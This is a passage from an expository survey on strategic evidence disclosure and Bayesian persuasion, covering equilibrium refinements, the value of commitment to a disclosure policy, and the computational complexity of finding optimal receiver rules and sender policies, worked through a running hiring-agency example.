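In the last of these, the agency shows no certificates and the firm rejects everyone. If the agency did show one, the firm would assume that it belonged to one of the five bad holders. The agency therefore gains nothing by showing one, and the firm never finds out that its assumption is wrong. This can happen only because some bad applicants have certificates. If all the holders were good, the firm could not doubt a certificate and would hire anyone who had one.

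Hoefer and colleagues work out how much the receiver can lose from ending up in the wrong equilibrium. After any message, she chooses the decision that is more likely to be right, so she is right at least half the time in every equilibrium. Committing to a rule can at best make her right every time, so her payoff with commitment is at most twice her payoff in the worst equilibrium.

The gap can be as large as a factor of two. Suppose half of all applicants are good and hold a certificate that no bad applicant has. A firm that commits to hiring only certificate holders is always right. Without that commitment, if the agency stays silent about everyone, each applicant is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm may as well hire them all. The agency then has no reason to show a certificate, and the firm is right half the time. In the main example, the ratio is 85 to 65, or about 1.3.

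Economists' standard tests for unreasonable beliefs mostly depend on which senders could gain from an unexpected message. These tests don't help the firm, because the agency would gain just as much from getting a bad certificate holder hired as from getting a good one hired.

Hart and colleagues rule out bad equilibria with their fourth condition, the slight advantage of the whole truth, which they call *truth-leaning*. They suppose that the sender gets a tiny reward for showing everything he has, and that there is a tiny chance he does so regardless of his interests. As both shrink toward zero, the sender shows everything whenever no other message would serve him better. A receiver who sees an unexpected message takes it at face value, as the whole truth from someone with exactly that evidence.

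In the hiring example, the whole truth means all of an applicant's papers. If nobody shows certificates and one turns up, the firm should treat it as coming from an ordinary certificate holder, who is good with probability 25/30, and hire the applicant. This rules out the outcome in which the firm rejects everyone. It also rules out the outcome in which a letter is enough to be hired. A certificate would also get an applicant hired there, so the agency would show it for everyone who had one. Only 10 of the 30 applicants still shown with just a letter would be good, so the firm would stop hiring them. The remaining outcome has 85 right decisions, the same as under the best rule.

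Truth-leaning assumes that people have a slight preference for openness, or that receivers expect one. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) shows that it can also be self-contradictory when the receiver has only a few possible actions. For example, an aircraft manufacturer wants a regulator to approve a new design, which is equally likely to be good or bad. If the design is bad, the manufacturer has evidence of this two thirds of the time and can withhold it. The regulator approves only if the probability that the design is good is at least two thirds.

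If the manufacturer always disclosed bad evidence, a silent manufacturer's design would be good with probability 3/4, and the regulator would approve it. The manufacturer would then do better to withhold bad evidence. But if it always withheld, the probability would be only 1/2. In every equilibrium, the regulator rejects all designs, and the manufacturer withholds bad evidence at least a quarter of the time. Since it gets rejected either way, truth-leaning requires it to disclose everything, which would lead the regulator to approve silent manufacturers again. So no equilibrium is truth-leaning. Jiang solves this by adding a small random element to the regulator's preferences, so that a silent manufacturer always has some chance of approval. The manufacturer then always withholds bad evidence, and this remains an equilibrium as the random element shrinks to zero.

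Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, assume no preference for the truth. They let the sender announce a different way of using his messages. An equilibrium fails their test if there is a group of states in which he would gain from the announcement if the receiver interpreted it correctly, and only a sender in one of those states would be both able and willing to follow it. An equilibrium that passes is *coalition-proof*.

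The outcome in which the firm rejects everyone is not coalition-proof. The agency could announce that it will show every certificate it has. It could do this only for the 30 holders, 25 of whom are good, so the firm would hire them. The outcome in which a letter is enough is coalition-proof, because the agency could gain only for the 40 applicants who have no papers, and it has no way to make the firm want them. The equilibrium in which the firm is right only half the time is also coalition-proof, because the firm already hires everyone. Coalition-proofness therefore rules out pointless distrust by the firm, but it does not guarantee the firm its best outcome.

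The two approaches agree more closely when the receiver chooses an amount. Gieczewski and Titova show that in the games of Hart and colleagues, every truth-leaning equilibrium is coalition-proof. If no two groups of senders would get exactly the same payoff by pooling, both approaches also select the payoffs under the receiver's best rule. In the version of the hiring example where the firm pays each applicant a wage equal to the probability that he or she is good, the agency would show every certificate and letter under either approach.

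This agreement depends on *betweenness*, which means that if the receiver's belief is a mixture of two others, the sender's payoff lies between his payoffs from those two. Gieczewski and Titova give an example where this fails. A centrist incumbent who only wants to be re-elected knows whether the left-wing or the right-wing challenger would suit a voter better, and can prove it or stay silent. Each challenger is equally likely to be the better one. The voter gets 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the other and 0.9 from the incumbent.

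If the voter treats silence as a sign that, say, the left-wing challenger is better, the incumbent cannot win by staying silent and has no reason to hide the truth. The voter then learns which challenger to elect and gets 1. But the incumbent could announce that his silence means nothing, since he would want to stay silent in either case. The voter would have to agree and would re-elect him. So in the only coalition-proof outcome, he stays silent and the voter gets 0.9. Some other games have no coalition-proof equilibrium, and Gieczewski and Titova construct one with only three states.

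## When the informed party commits to a disclosure policy first: persuasion with evidence

Unlike the receiver's best yes-or-no rule, the sender's best plan often needs to be enforced. Suppose he announces a *disclosure policy*, which specifies the probability that he sends each message in each state, and is bound to follow it. The receiver commits to nothing. She knows the policy, sees the message, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and does whatever seems best to her.

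### The prosecutor

The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A defendant is guilty with probability 30%. The judge has the same payoffs as the firm, and the prosecutor has the same payoffs as the agency, with conviction in place of hiring. The prosecutor chooses an investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and must report the full result to the judge. She always acquits if he investigates nothing, and convicts 30% of the time if he finds out the whole truth.

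The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones then get a report of guilt. A judge who reads such a report thinks guilt and innocence equally likely, so she is willing to convict, and she convicts all 60. She does this knowing that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

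The model assumes that an indifferent receiver does what the sender wants. Otherwise the prosecutor would have to make the receiver slightly prefer to convict. Dughmi and Xu (2016) include this slight preference in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, where the chance of guilt is one-third and the prosecutor claims guilt for "just under half" of the innocent.

The judge never acquits a guilty defendant, because the prosecutor does best by reporting every guilty defendant as guilty. When she convicts, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, because otherwise he could report a few more innocent defendants as guilty and she would still convict. She therefore gives the right verdict in 70 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

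Her estimate of guilt is 50% in 60 cases and zero in the other 40, so on average it is still the 30% she began with. Little (2023) proves in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* that any rational receiver's average estimate equals her prior. The prosecutor can choose how her estimates spread around that average, and he puts as many cases as possible at exactly the 50% she needs to convict. If the prior probability of guilt is *q*, at most a share 2*q* of cases can end up there.

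Hoefer and colleagues prove the same ceiling for their model. The receiver accepts a message only if the acceptable states behind it are at least as probable as the rejectable ones. Across all accepted messages, the rejectable states are no more probable in total than the acceptable ones, whose total probability is at most *q*. The sender's chance of acceptance is therefore at most 2*q*, or 1 if *q* is above one half. The proof doesn't depend on which messages are available in which states, so the ceiling also applies to a sender with evidence.

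In the hiring example, 35 of 100 applicants are good, and the agency can get at most 70 hired. If it could say anything about anyone and commit to a policy, it would reach that maximum by calling the 35 good applicants and 35 of the bad ones "strong" and the other 30 "weak". The firm would hire the 70 "strong" applicants and make the right decision on 65 of the 100, the same number as if it hired nobody.

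### When the agency has to show papers

Hoefer and colleagues call the sender's problem *constrained persuasion* when evidence limits the messages he can send. The agency can now show a certificate, show a letter or stay silent. To reach 70, it would need to get 35 bad applicants hired. Only 25 bad applicants have letters, so at least ten would have to come from the 40 applicants with no papers.

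The agency can only stay silent about those 40 applicants, who have no papers and are all bad. The firm would hire on silence only if the agency were also silent about at least 40 good applicants, and there are only 35. The agency therefore cannot get the 40 hired, and it can do no better than show only the letter for each of the other 60. The firm hires all 60 and makes the right decision on 75 of the 100 applicants.

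With evidence, the agency thus gets ten fewer hires and the firm makes ten more right decisions. The 35 good applicants would be enough to get ten more bad ones hired, but the agency cannot group applicants who have no letter with those who do.

The agency needs no commitment to carry out this policy, since the outcome is one of the equilibria that exist when nobody commits.

A small change to the example makes commitment matter. Suppose certificates replace letters, so that the 30 certificate holders have no letter. The letter then covers only ten good applicants and 20 bad ones, and if the agency showed it for all 30, the firm would reject them all. The agency's best policy is to:

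- show all 30 certificates;
- show the letter for the ten good letter holders and ten of the 20 bad ones;
- stay silent about everyone else.

The firm hires 50 applicants. It is right about 85, because it hires all 35 good ones and rejects 50 of the 65 bad ones. The firm would be willing to hire 20 more bad applicants if they were pooled with the 25 good certificate holders, but none of the applicants it rejects has a certificate.

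The agency would be tempted to break this policy. It holds letters for ten bad applicants, and once the firm trusts letters, the agency would rather show those too, to get those applicants hired. The firm can foresee this, so without commitment it rejects everyone with a letter, and the agency gets at most its 30 certificate holders hired.

| | Certificate holders also have a letter: hired | Firm right | Certificate holders have no letter: hired | Firm right |
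|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency commits and can say anything | 70 | 65 | 70 | 65 |
| Agency commits and must show papers | 60 | 75 | 50 | 85 |
| Nobody commits, agency's best equilibrium | 60 | 75 | 30 | 85 |
| Firm commits | 30 | 85 | 30 | 85 |

When certificate holders have no letter, the agency's commitment brings it 20 more hires and does not change the firm's payoff. Half of those 20 are good, and the firm's gains from hiring them equal its losses from hiring the other half.

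The agency needs commitment only in the version where it must treat identical applicants differently, showing the letter for ten of the bad letter holders and withholding it for the other ten. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, find the same connection for senders who can say anything. With finitely many states and actions, and leaving aside coincidences in the payoffs, a sender gains from commitment exactly when his best committed policy has to randomise. The prosecutor's best policy has to, since it separates some innocent defendants from others at random. If the law banned investigations that randomise, his best option would be to find out the whole truth, and he would win 30 convictions.

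Kamenica and Lin apply this to schools. If a school benefits from committing to a grading policy, such as a cap on average grades, then it must also prefer to grade unfairly, giving different grades to students who are alike in every way that matters to the school or to employers. With two actions and many states, commitment is valuable for about three quarters of all possible combinations of preferences.

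### How much the sender can gain

Commitment can at most double the receiver's payoff, but Hoefer and colleagues show that the sender's gain has no such limit. They use their small example, in which the state is acceptable with probability 0.25 and rejectable with probability 0.75, and neither of the two messages proves anything. Without commitment, the sender in this example never wins acceptance.

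A committed sender always uses the first message in the acceptable state, which has probability 0.25. In the rejectable state, he uses it a third of the time, which adds another 0.25 to the probability that he sends it. The receiver is then indifferent after the first message and accepts, so the sender gets accepted half the time instead of never.

The ratio of the agency's payoff with commitment to its payoff without commitment can be arbitrarily large even when the payoff without commitment is positive. Suppose there are 25 good applicants and 75 bad ones, and one of the good ones has a certificate that no bad applicant could have. Everyone else can send only the two uninformative messages. The agency gets only the certified applicant hired without commitment, but gets 50 applicants hired with it. This ratio grows without bound as certificates become rarer.

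### What silence can mean

Hoefer and colleagues show that when the sender can stay silent in every state and the receiver has only two actions, the sender needs to consider only two patterns to find his best policy.

Suppose first that the receiver accepts when the sender stays silent. The sender can then replace every other accepted message with silence. Each accepted message, including silence, was at least as likely to come from an acceptable state as from a rejectable one. The same is true of the combined message, so the receiver still accepts silence. The sender now uses evidence only in states where the receiver rejects.

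If the receiver rejects silence, the sender can replace every other rejected message with silence in the same way. The receiver then rejects only when the sender is silent and accepts whenever he shows a paper. In the hiring example, the 40 applicants with no papers rule out the first pattern, so the agency's best policy follows the second.

A small change reverses this. Suppose five of the 40 applicants with no other papers have a report of a failed test, and that certificate holders have letters again. The agency can now stay silent about all 35 good applicants and the 35 bad ones who have no documents, and show the five failed tests and the letters of the 25 bad applicants who have one. The firm hires everyone about whom the agency is silent. It rejects anyone whose failed test or letter it sees, because under this policy the agency shows letters only for bad applicants. The five added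 reports therefore raise the number of people hired from 60 to 70 and lower the firm's right decisions from 75 to 65.

The extreme case is *proof of membership*, where the sender can prove any true statement. The agency then stays silent about all 35 good applicants and 35 of the bad ones, and proves that the remaining 30 are bad. This reaches the ceiling of 70 hires. If at least half of the applicants were good, the agency would stay silent about everyone and get them all hired. This is the reverse of unravelling, in which the buyer treats silence as the worst possible news. Because the agency has committed to proving that certain applicants are bad, its silence about an applicant is mildly good news.

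Silence cannot work like this under delegation, because a firm that commits to hiring when the agency stays silent ends up hiring everyone. In persuasion, the agency's promise stops it from overusing silence. Silence also makes the sender's best policy quick to compute, but not the receiver's best rule.

A sender who cannot stay silent may be unable to persuade the receiver at all. In the example of the application form that requires exactly one diploma, suppose 30 good applicants have both an accounting and a law diploma, 35 bad ones have only the accounting diploma, and 35 bad ones have only the law diploma. The bad applicants with only an accounting diploma must attach it, so the firm would accept that diploma only if at least 35 good applicants attached it too. The same is true of the law diploma. There are only 30 good applicants, so no policy gets anyone hired. If the form could be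 left blank, the agency could leave it blank for the 30 good applicants and 30 of the bad ones, and the firm would hire all 60.

The merging argument works only when there are two actions. If the firm could offer a senior post, a junior post or nothing, the agency could still stay silent instead of sending any message that leads to the same decision as silence. But it would have to sort the remaining messages between the other two decisions, and staying silent would not help with that.

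### Whether an informed party can commit

Informed parties often have no obvious way to commit to a disclosure policy. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) notes that it is hard to monitor whether a sender follows his policy, and that a receiver who doubts that he does may ignore him. The paper proposes a milder kind of policy, which never requires the sender to send a message he likes less than no disclosure. This condition has little effect in yes-or-no cases. The prosecutor's policy already meets it, because the judge would acquit everyone without an investigation, and no report can do worse than that. But the prosecutor would still prefer to report guilt after finding a defendant innocent.

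Little goes further and doubts that models with commitment explain much real persuasion. For example, a politician can hardly promise not to exaggerate during a heated campaign. Little finds commitment more plausible when the sender sets up a lasting institution, as when a media owner gives editors general guidance on covering the government, or commissions a study whose result the receiver is certain to see.

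Kamenica and Gentzkow point to similar cases. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, under the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, and they willingly disclose the rest. Leading medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. Neither rule requires the sender to find out everything, so he can still limit what he learns.

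Kamenica and Gentzkow show that under the best policy, the prosecutor never wants to keep investigating, whatever the first investigation finds. This argument is weaker if he has private information from the start. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) studies a sender who has private information and cannot commit to running no extra tests in secret. If there are enough types of sender, none of them too rare, his payoff in every equilibrium is lower than his payoff under commitment by at least a fixed amount.

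The hiring agency is in a harder position than the prosecutor because it already knows who is good. It can't choose to learn less, so it has to promise to withhold papers it has. A fixed format can help. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, suggests that a school could randomize its grades by basing them partly on something unrelated to ability, such as attendance. Similarly, the agency could promise to withhold letters for bad applicants with even file numbers, and an auditor could check each file. But the auditor would need to know which applicants are bad, and a firm that could use such an auditor would have little need for the agency.

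Checking totals is much easier. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, assume that the receiver cannot see how the sender assigns messages but sees how often he uses each one, as employers can see a university's grade distribution. If certificate holders have no letter in the hiring example, the firm would expect 30 certificates, 20 letters and 50 silences from every 100 applicants. The agency could not show an extra letter without withdrawing another. Swapping a good applicant for a bad one would still leave it with 50 hires, so it has no reason to cheat. Lin and Liu show that every disclosure policy is credible in this sense if the sender's payoff does not depend on the state.

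The agency doesn't gain from following its policy either, so a slight preference for the wrong applicants would be enough to make it deviate. In Lin and Liu's example, 30% of a dealer's used cars are good. The dealer gets 2 for any car sold, 1 for an unsold good car and 0 for an unsold bad one. With full commitment, the dealer would pass all the good cars and 3/7 of the bad ones, and would sell 60% of the cars. If buyers see only how many cars pass, the dealer can pass bad cars in place of good ones and keep the good ones. Buyers expect this, so no car is sold. An agency that could easily place its good applicants elsewhere would face the same problem. A school that gains more from placing its able students than its weak ones would not, because swapping them would hurt it.

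Reputation, like totals, needs a large number of cases. In *Persuasion for the Long Run*, Best and Quigley (2017) consider a patient sender who faces a series of receivers, each of whom looks at his record. He can match the payoff he would get with commitment only if receivers can check his past statements perfectly and his best policy does not randomise. The agency's policy does randomise, because it withholds half of the bad letters. Even when the agency is honest, half of the people hired with a letter should turn out to be bad, so a firm that makes a bad hire cannot tell an honest agency from one that shows every letter.

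How the record is kept can make up for this. The later version of *Persuasion for the long run* finds that when receivers see all the feedback, in many cases they must occasionally punish the sender even though he has kept to his policy. If the record shows only coarse summary statistics, as on many websites, he can reach the committed payoff without this punishment. *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* takes a different approach and reaches a result close to Lin and Liu's. A long relationship gives the sender whatever he could get if he had to keep his totals fixed, which is the full committed payoff if his payoff does not depend on the state. Pei (2023), in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, finds conditions under which a patient sender can also reach the committed payoff if receivers are unsure how much he dislikes lying.

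Little accepts these results but thinks they show less than they seem to, because a repeated game may produce the same payoffs as commitment even if commitment isn't what makes real persuasion work. He also notes that the sender needs a good idea of the receiver's prior and of how sure she must be before she says yes. This matters for the agency when certificate holders have no letter. The firm is indifferent about the 20 applicants with letters, so if it required a 51% chance that an applicant is good, it would reject all of them. The agency would have to show one fewer bad letter to be safe. When certificate holders do have letters, 58% of the 60 applicants are good, so the policy would still work with a 51% requirement.

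Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender's payoff with commitment is the most he can get in any communication game, whether he relies on talk, proof or costly signals, so it is a useful limit even when he cannot commit. As long as the firm decides for itself after hearing from the agency, it will hire at most 70 of the 100 applicants on average.

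## How hard it is to compute the best rule and the best policy

The firm in the hiring example found its best rule by comparing all eight. It can accept or refuse each message, so every extra document doubles the number of rules. With 20 documents there are about a million rules, which a computer can check in seconds. With 100 there are about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to check. An agency that commits to a disclosure policy has a similar problem, because it has to decide which documents to make persuasive. Hoefer and colleagues worked out when the firm or the agency can find its best choice without checking every option.

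### What makes a problem hard

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. Searching through every rule is not fast, because each new document doubles the time it takes. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions can be checked fast, though many of them seem slow to solve. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, and the hardness results for persuasion and delegation assume this.

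Sher showed that finding the receiver's best rule is NP-hard by reducing a known hard problem to it. Suppose there are four diplomas, A to D, and eight equally common kinds of applicant. Four kinds are good and hold two diplomas each: A and B, A and C, A and D, or B and C. The other four are bad and hold one diploma each. Every applicant attaches exactly one diploma to the application. To hire all the good applicants, the firm must accept at least one diploma from every pair, and each diploma it accepts lets in one bad kind. Accepting A and B gives two errors, and no rule gives fewer. For any list of pairs, the smallest number of errors equals the size of the smallest set of diplomas that includes at least one from every pair. Finding that set is an NP-hard problem called *vertex cover*, so a fast method for finding the firm's best rule would solve it too.

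If the best rule is too hard to compute, a fast method may still find one with a payoff close to the best possible. The method's *approximation factor* measures how close. A factor of 1.5 means that the best possible payoff is never more than 1.5 times the method's payoff, and a factor of 1 means that the method always finds a best rule.

### The receiver can always get half

A receiver can get within a factor of 2 of the best rule without looking at the evidence, by choosing the better of accepting everyone and rejecting everyone. One of the two is right at least half the time, so no rule can be right more than twice as often.

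The better of the two is also what she would get without evidence. To guarantee a factor below 2, a method must therefore gain something from the evidence in the cases where it matters most. Hoefer and colleagues prove that guaranteeing any fixed factor below 2, even 1.99, is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it in general unless P = NP.

Their proof uses cases in which half of all applicants are good. Suppose these come in equal numbers from many trades, and a good applicant holds every certificate that his or her trade issues but none from other trades. Bad applicants hold assortments from several trades. The firm can hire all the good applicants by accepting one certificate from each trade, and it would like to choose certificates that few bad applicants hold. Consider two possibilities:

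- Some choice of one certificate per trade lets in only 1% of the bad applicants. The firm can then be right 99.5% of the time.
- Any choice that covers at least 1% of the trades lets in more than 99% of the bad applicants. If the firm covers that many trades, it is wrong about nearly all the bad applicants. If it covers fewer, it is wrong about nearly all the good ones. Either way it is right less than 50.5% of the time.

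A method with a factor of 1.9 would be right at least 52% of the time in the first case, which is impossible in the second, so its result would reveal which case the firm is in. Hoefer and colleagues show that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard.

Such an extreme contrast comes from magnifying a smaller one. Suppose the best choice lets in either one bad applicant in 10,000 or at least five in 100. Now replace the bad applicants with every team of 100 of them, where a team can show any evidence that one of its members holds. The same choice lets in about 1% of the teams in the first case and more than 99% in the second.

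Letting applicants stay silent does not make the firm's problem easier, because a firm that rejects silent applicants faces the same choice among certificates as before.

### When each applicant has few documents

The good applicants in that proof each hold many certificates. If no state has more than *d* messages, Hoefer and colleagues can guarantee a factor of 2 − 1/*d*², which is 1.75 for two messages, about 1.89 for three and 1.99 for ten.

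Hoefer and colleagues use *linear programming*, a fast way to find the best values for a set of quantities subject to limits on their weighted sums. It does not directly apply because the receiver must accept or refuse each message outright, so they first let her accept messages by fractions, such as 0.7, and solve that easier problem. They then turn each fraction into a yes or no with a weighted coin, so that 0.7 becomes a yes 70% of the time. The coin tosses happen once, before she announces her rule.

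The case with two messages per state shows why this works. The linear program gives each state a score *c* between 0 and 1 for how correctly it treats that state. In an acceptable state, the score is at most the sum of the two fractions, so at least one fraction is *c*/2 or more, and the receiver accepts with at least that probability. In a rejectable state, the score is at most 1 minus the average of the fractions, so they add up to at most 2 − 2*c*, and she rejects with probability at least 2*c* − 1.

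Let *A* and *B* be the average scores from acceptable and rejectable states, weighted by the prior, and let *r* be the total probability of rejectable states. No rule can earn more than *A* + *B*. The receiver has three rules to choose from:

| Rule | Probability of a right decision |
|---|---|
| Accept everyone | at least *A* |
| Reject everyone | *r* |
| Toss the coins | at least *A*/2 + 2*B* − *r*, on average |

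Adding 1.5 times the first figure to the other two cancels *r* and gives a total of at least 2*A* + 2*B*. The weights add up to 3.5, so the best of the three rules earns at least 2/3.5 of the maximum, which puts it within a factor of 1.75 of the maximum.

With two messages per state, a more elaborate method reaches a factor of 1.1. If the receiver accepts just one of a rejectable state's two messages, she is certain to be wrong there, but the linear program still gives that state a score of one half. A formula with a product avoids this. If *x* and *y* represent the two messages, with 1 for "refuse" and −1 for "accept", then (1 + *x* + *y* + *xy*)/4 equals 1 if she refuses both and 0 otherwise.

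Linear programming cannot handle the product, but *semidefinite programming* can handle a relaxed version. Each number becomes an arrow of length 1 in a space with many dimensions, and the product becomes a measure of how closely two arrows align, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. Hoefer and colleagues solve this relaxed problem, then turn the arrows back into decisions by picking a random direction and checking on which side of a threshold each arrow falls. The threshold depends on how close the arrow is to a fixed arrow that stands for "refuse". They tuned the threshold by computer and proved with computer assistance that the factor never exceeds 1.1. No fast method can get the factor arbitrarily close to 1, because the problem with pairs of diplomas is hard to approximate to better than some fixed factor.

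### When the receiver can find the best rule exactly

Under foresight, each acceptable state has a message that is hardest to copy in rejectable states. Sher shows that finding the best rule is then a *maximum flow* problem, like finding the most water that can run through a network of pipes. Fast methods for solving such problems have existed for decades.

The hiring example has foresight. Let 25 units of water enter at the good applicants with certificates and 10 at the good applicants with only a letter. Up to 5 units can drain at the bad applicants with certificates, 20 at the bad applicants with only a letter, and 40 at the bad applicants with no papers. A pipe of unlimited size joins a good group to a bad group if the bad group can copy the good group's hardest message. Water from the good applicants with certificates can therefore drain only at the bad applicants with certificates,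 where at most 5 units can leave. Water from the good applicants with only a letter can drain there or at the bad applicants with only a letter.

At most 15 units can flow through the pipes, which is the smallest number of errors the firm can make. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow equals the smallest total capacity of any set of pipes whose removal would stop the flow. Here that set is the drain of capacity 5 and the inlet of capacity 10, which correspond to the five bad applicants that the best rule hires and the ten good ones it turns away. The flow also proves that no rule makes fewer errors, because it pairs good applicants with bad ones in the same way as the L-principle.

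With foresight, the best rule can also treat similar evidence alike, and the listener gains nothing from asking questions. Without foresight, both can fail. In the example where a speaker may show two of five facts, the listener wants to accept if at least three support him. Her best rule without questions accepts a speaker who shows facts 1 and 2 but not one who shows facts 1 and 4, and it makes errors in four of the 32 cases. She does better by asking the speaker to name three supporting facts and demanding to see two of them, picked at random. A speaker with three or more supporting facts always passes, one with exactly two passes a third of the time, and one with fewer never passes. Exactly two facts support the speaker in ten of the cases, so she makes 3⅓ errors on average.

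Sher proves that a linear program always finds the best conversation of this type, with or without foresight. The same program finds the best rule without conversation if we also require certain quantities to be whole numbers, but that requirement makes the problem hard. A receiver who can ask random questions may therefore get a better rule that is also easier to find.

The best rule is also easy to compute when evidence is nested, even without foresight. The firm can start from the narrowest group and work outwards. Hiring only certificate holders brings in 20 more good applicants than bad ones, hiring all letter holders brings in 10 more, and hiring everyone brings in 30 fewer, so the firm should hire only certificate holders. With many nested groups, the firm compares hiring each whole group with the best choices it has already found inside that group. Hoefer and colleagues use a similar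 procedure when the lists of messages are nested.

### The sender's policy

A committed sender who can say anything can also find his best policy with a linear program, if there are few enough states to list. Dughmi and Xu show that the problem can become hard when there are too many. For example, an adviser who knows whether each of 50 stocks will do badly, moderately or well faces 3⁵⁰ states. If the stocks vary independently but with different odds, researchers believe that no fast method can calculate even his best payoff.

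Limits on evidence make the sender's problem hard even when there are few states. All the difficulty is in choosing which messages the firm should accept. Once the agency has chosen them, a linear program finds the best policy by computing how many applicants of each kind to assign to each message, with at least as many good applicants as bad ones assigned to each accepted message.

Hoefer and colleagues show how severe this can be with a case in which some documents conflict. In hiring terms, each certificate has one good holder, who has nothing else to show. For certain pairs of certificates, three bad applicants hold both, and everyone must show exactly one. The firm accepts a certificate only if no more than one bad applicant shows it. It can never accept both certificates of a pair, because at least two of the three bad holders must show the same one. Each accepted certificate gets two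 people hired, so the agency needs the largest set of certificates that contains none of these pairs. This is the *independent set* problem, which is NP-hard even to approximate roughly.

The agency can fall back on a crude method that makes only one message persuasive, trying each message in turn and keeping the best result. With *m* messages, the most productive message in the best policy accounts for at least 1/*m* of that policy's acceptances, so this method comes within a factor of *m* of the best policy. No fast method can do much better in general. (Hoefer and colleagues state this limit in terms of the number of states, but their construction has one message per certificate and extra states for the pairs, so it supports a limit in terms of the number of messages.) The receiver's fallback always gets her at least half of the best payoff, while the sender's may get him almost none of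 it.

This happens even if no applicant has more than two documents and each good one has just one. That case has foresight, so a flow calculation would find the firm's best rule. The two problems compare as follows:

| Evidence structure | Receiver's best rule | Sender's best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Factor 2, and no better | Factor near the number of messages |
| At most two messages per state | Factor 1.1 | No easier than in general |
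| Foresight | Exact | No easier than in general |
| Silence always possible | Factor 2, and no better | Exact |
| Any true statement provable | Exact | Exact |
| Laminar states | Exact | Exact |
| Laminar signals | Exact | NP-hard |
| One rejectable state | Exact | Exact |
| One acceptable state | Exact | NP-hard, but as close as desired |

The sender's problem is easier to solve when he can stay silent, because merging other messages into silence leaves only two patterns to consider. He solves a linear program for each and keeps the better result.

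### Splitting numbers into equal halves

The receiver's problem is simplest when only one state is acceptable. She needs to accept at most one of that state's messages, so she can try each in turn. Hoefer and colleagues show that the sender's problem in this case can encode the *partition* problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum.

Suppose there are three numbers, 1, 2 and 3, with one certificate for each. Nine people apply, and each must show one certificate. Three are good and hold all the certificates. Of the six bad applicants, one holds only the first certificate, two hold only the second and three hold only the third, so the agency can decide only which certificates the good applicants show. It can have one good applicant show the first and two show the second, matching the number of bad holders of each, or it can have all three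 show the third. In both cases the firm hires six of the nine people. This is the maximum, twice the share of good applicants, and the agency can reach it because 1 + 2 = 3.

The numbers 1, 1 and 3 do not split evenly. In the corresponding case there are 15 applicants, of whom five are good. Two bad applicants hold only the first certificate, two only the second and six only the third. The agency would need six good applicants to match the holders of the third certificate, so it cannot use that one. It uses four good applicants to match the holders of the first two certificates, and the fifth can show either of those. The firm hires nine people, or 0.6 of the total, instead of the two thirds it would hire if the numbers split evenly. A fast method for finding the agency's best policy could therefore be used to check whether any given list of numbers splits evenly.

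Partition is hard only when the numbers are enormous. When they are in the thousands, a table of every sum they can make gives the answer quickly. Other cases with one acceptable state stay hard even with small numbers, but the agency can get as close to the best policy as it likes by calculating for longer. It tries every combination of the few certificates that have many bad holders with no alternative, then adds others one at a time. The partition examples also have nested lists of messages. In the 2024 version of their paper, Hoefer and colleagues leave open how closely a fast method can approach the best policy for nested lists with several acceptable states.

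The agency could always reach two thirds if applicants could stay silent. With the numbers 1, 1 and 3, it would say nothing about the five good applicants and five of the bad ones. Without silence, it cannot use the third certificate because it has to take all six bad applicants who hold it or none of them.

*Selected Facts* (Antić and Chakraborty, 2024) gives the sender another way to divide such a group. The sender must show a fact but is also free to recommend accepting or rejecting. The agency could show the third certificate for all five good applicants and all six bad applicants who hold it, and recommend hiring all of them except one bad applicant. The firm would hire the ten it recommends. Each certificate now persuades the firm only when the agency recommends hiring, so the agency no longer has to choose between certificates. It only has to match bad applicants with good ones who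 can show the same fact, and fast matching algorithms already exist.

In the main hiring example, recommendations would raise the number of people hired from 60 to 70, the same number as when a committed agency can say anything about anyone. Antić and Chakraborty also find that the firm's payoff does not depend on how strongly the sender prefers some acceptances to others, although these preferences can affect which applicants get hired.

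### Finding an equilibrium

When nobody commits and the receiver has two actions, a fast method always finds an equilibrium. Hoefer and colleagues again use a flow of water, which now enters at the acceptable states, passes through any message available there, and drains at the rejectable states that share the message. If all the water drains, the sender can hide every acceptable state among rejectable ones, and the receiver rejects every message. If some water is left over, she accepts the messages it can reach. The method then removes those messages and the states that rely on them, and repeats the calculation with the rest. In an earlier version of the paper, Hoefer and colleagues note that there are never more rounds than states or messages, whichever are fewer.

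In the hiring example, the 35 good applicants can all stay silent, and the 40 bad applicants with no papers absorb all their water. The method stops immediately at the equilibrium in which the firm hires nobody, which is the worst of the three possible outcomes for both sides. If the firm considered only the 60 letter holders and required each to show a paper, 10 units of the good applicants' water would be left over. That water could reach both papers, so the firm would hire all 60.

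Finding a good equilibrium is harder than finding any equilibrium. The receiver's best rule is credible, so her best equilibrium gives her the same payoff as that rule and is just as hard to compute. The sender's best equilibrium is as hard to approximate as his best committed policy. The earlier version also claimed that the method finds a sequential equilibrium, which puts stricter conditions on beliefs. The 2024 version proves only that the method finds an ordinary equilibrium and conjectures that this equilibrium is also sequential.

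### Choosing which facts to present

A lawyer or campaigner often has many facts and must choose which to present. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, asks whether any selection of facts would raise the receiver's belief in a claim to a given level. Each fact rules out some possibilities. The receiver applies Bayes' rule to the facts she sees, without considering why she was not shown others.

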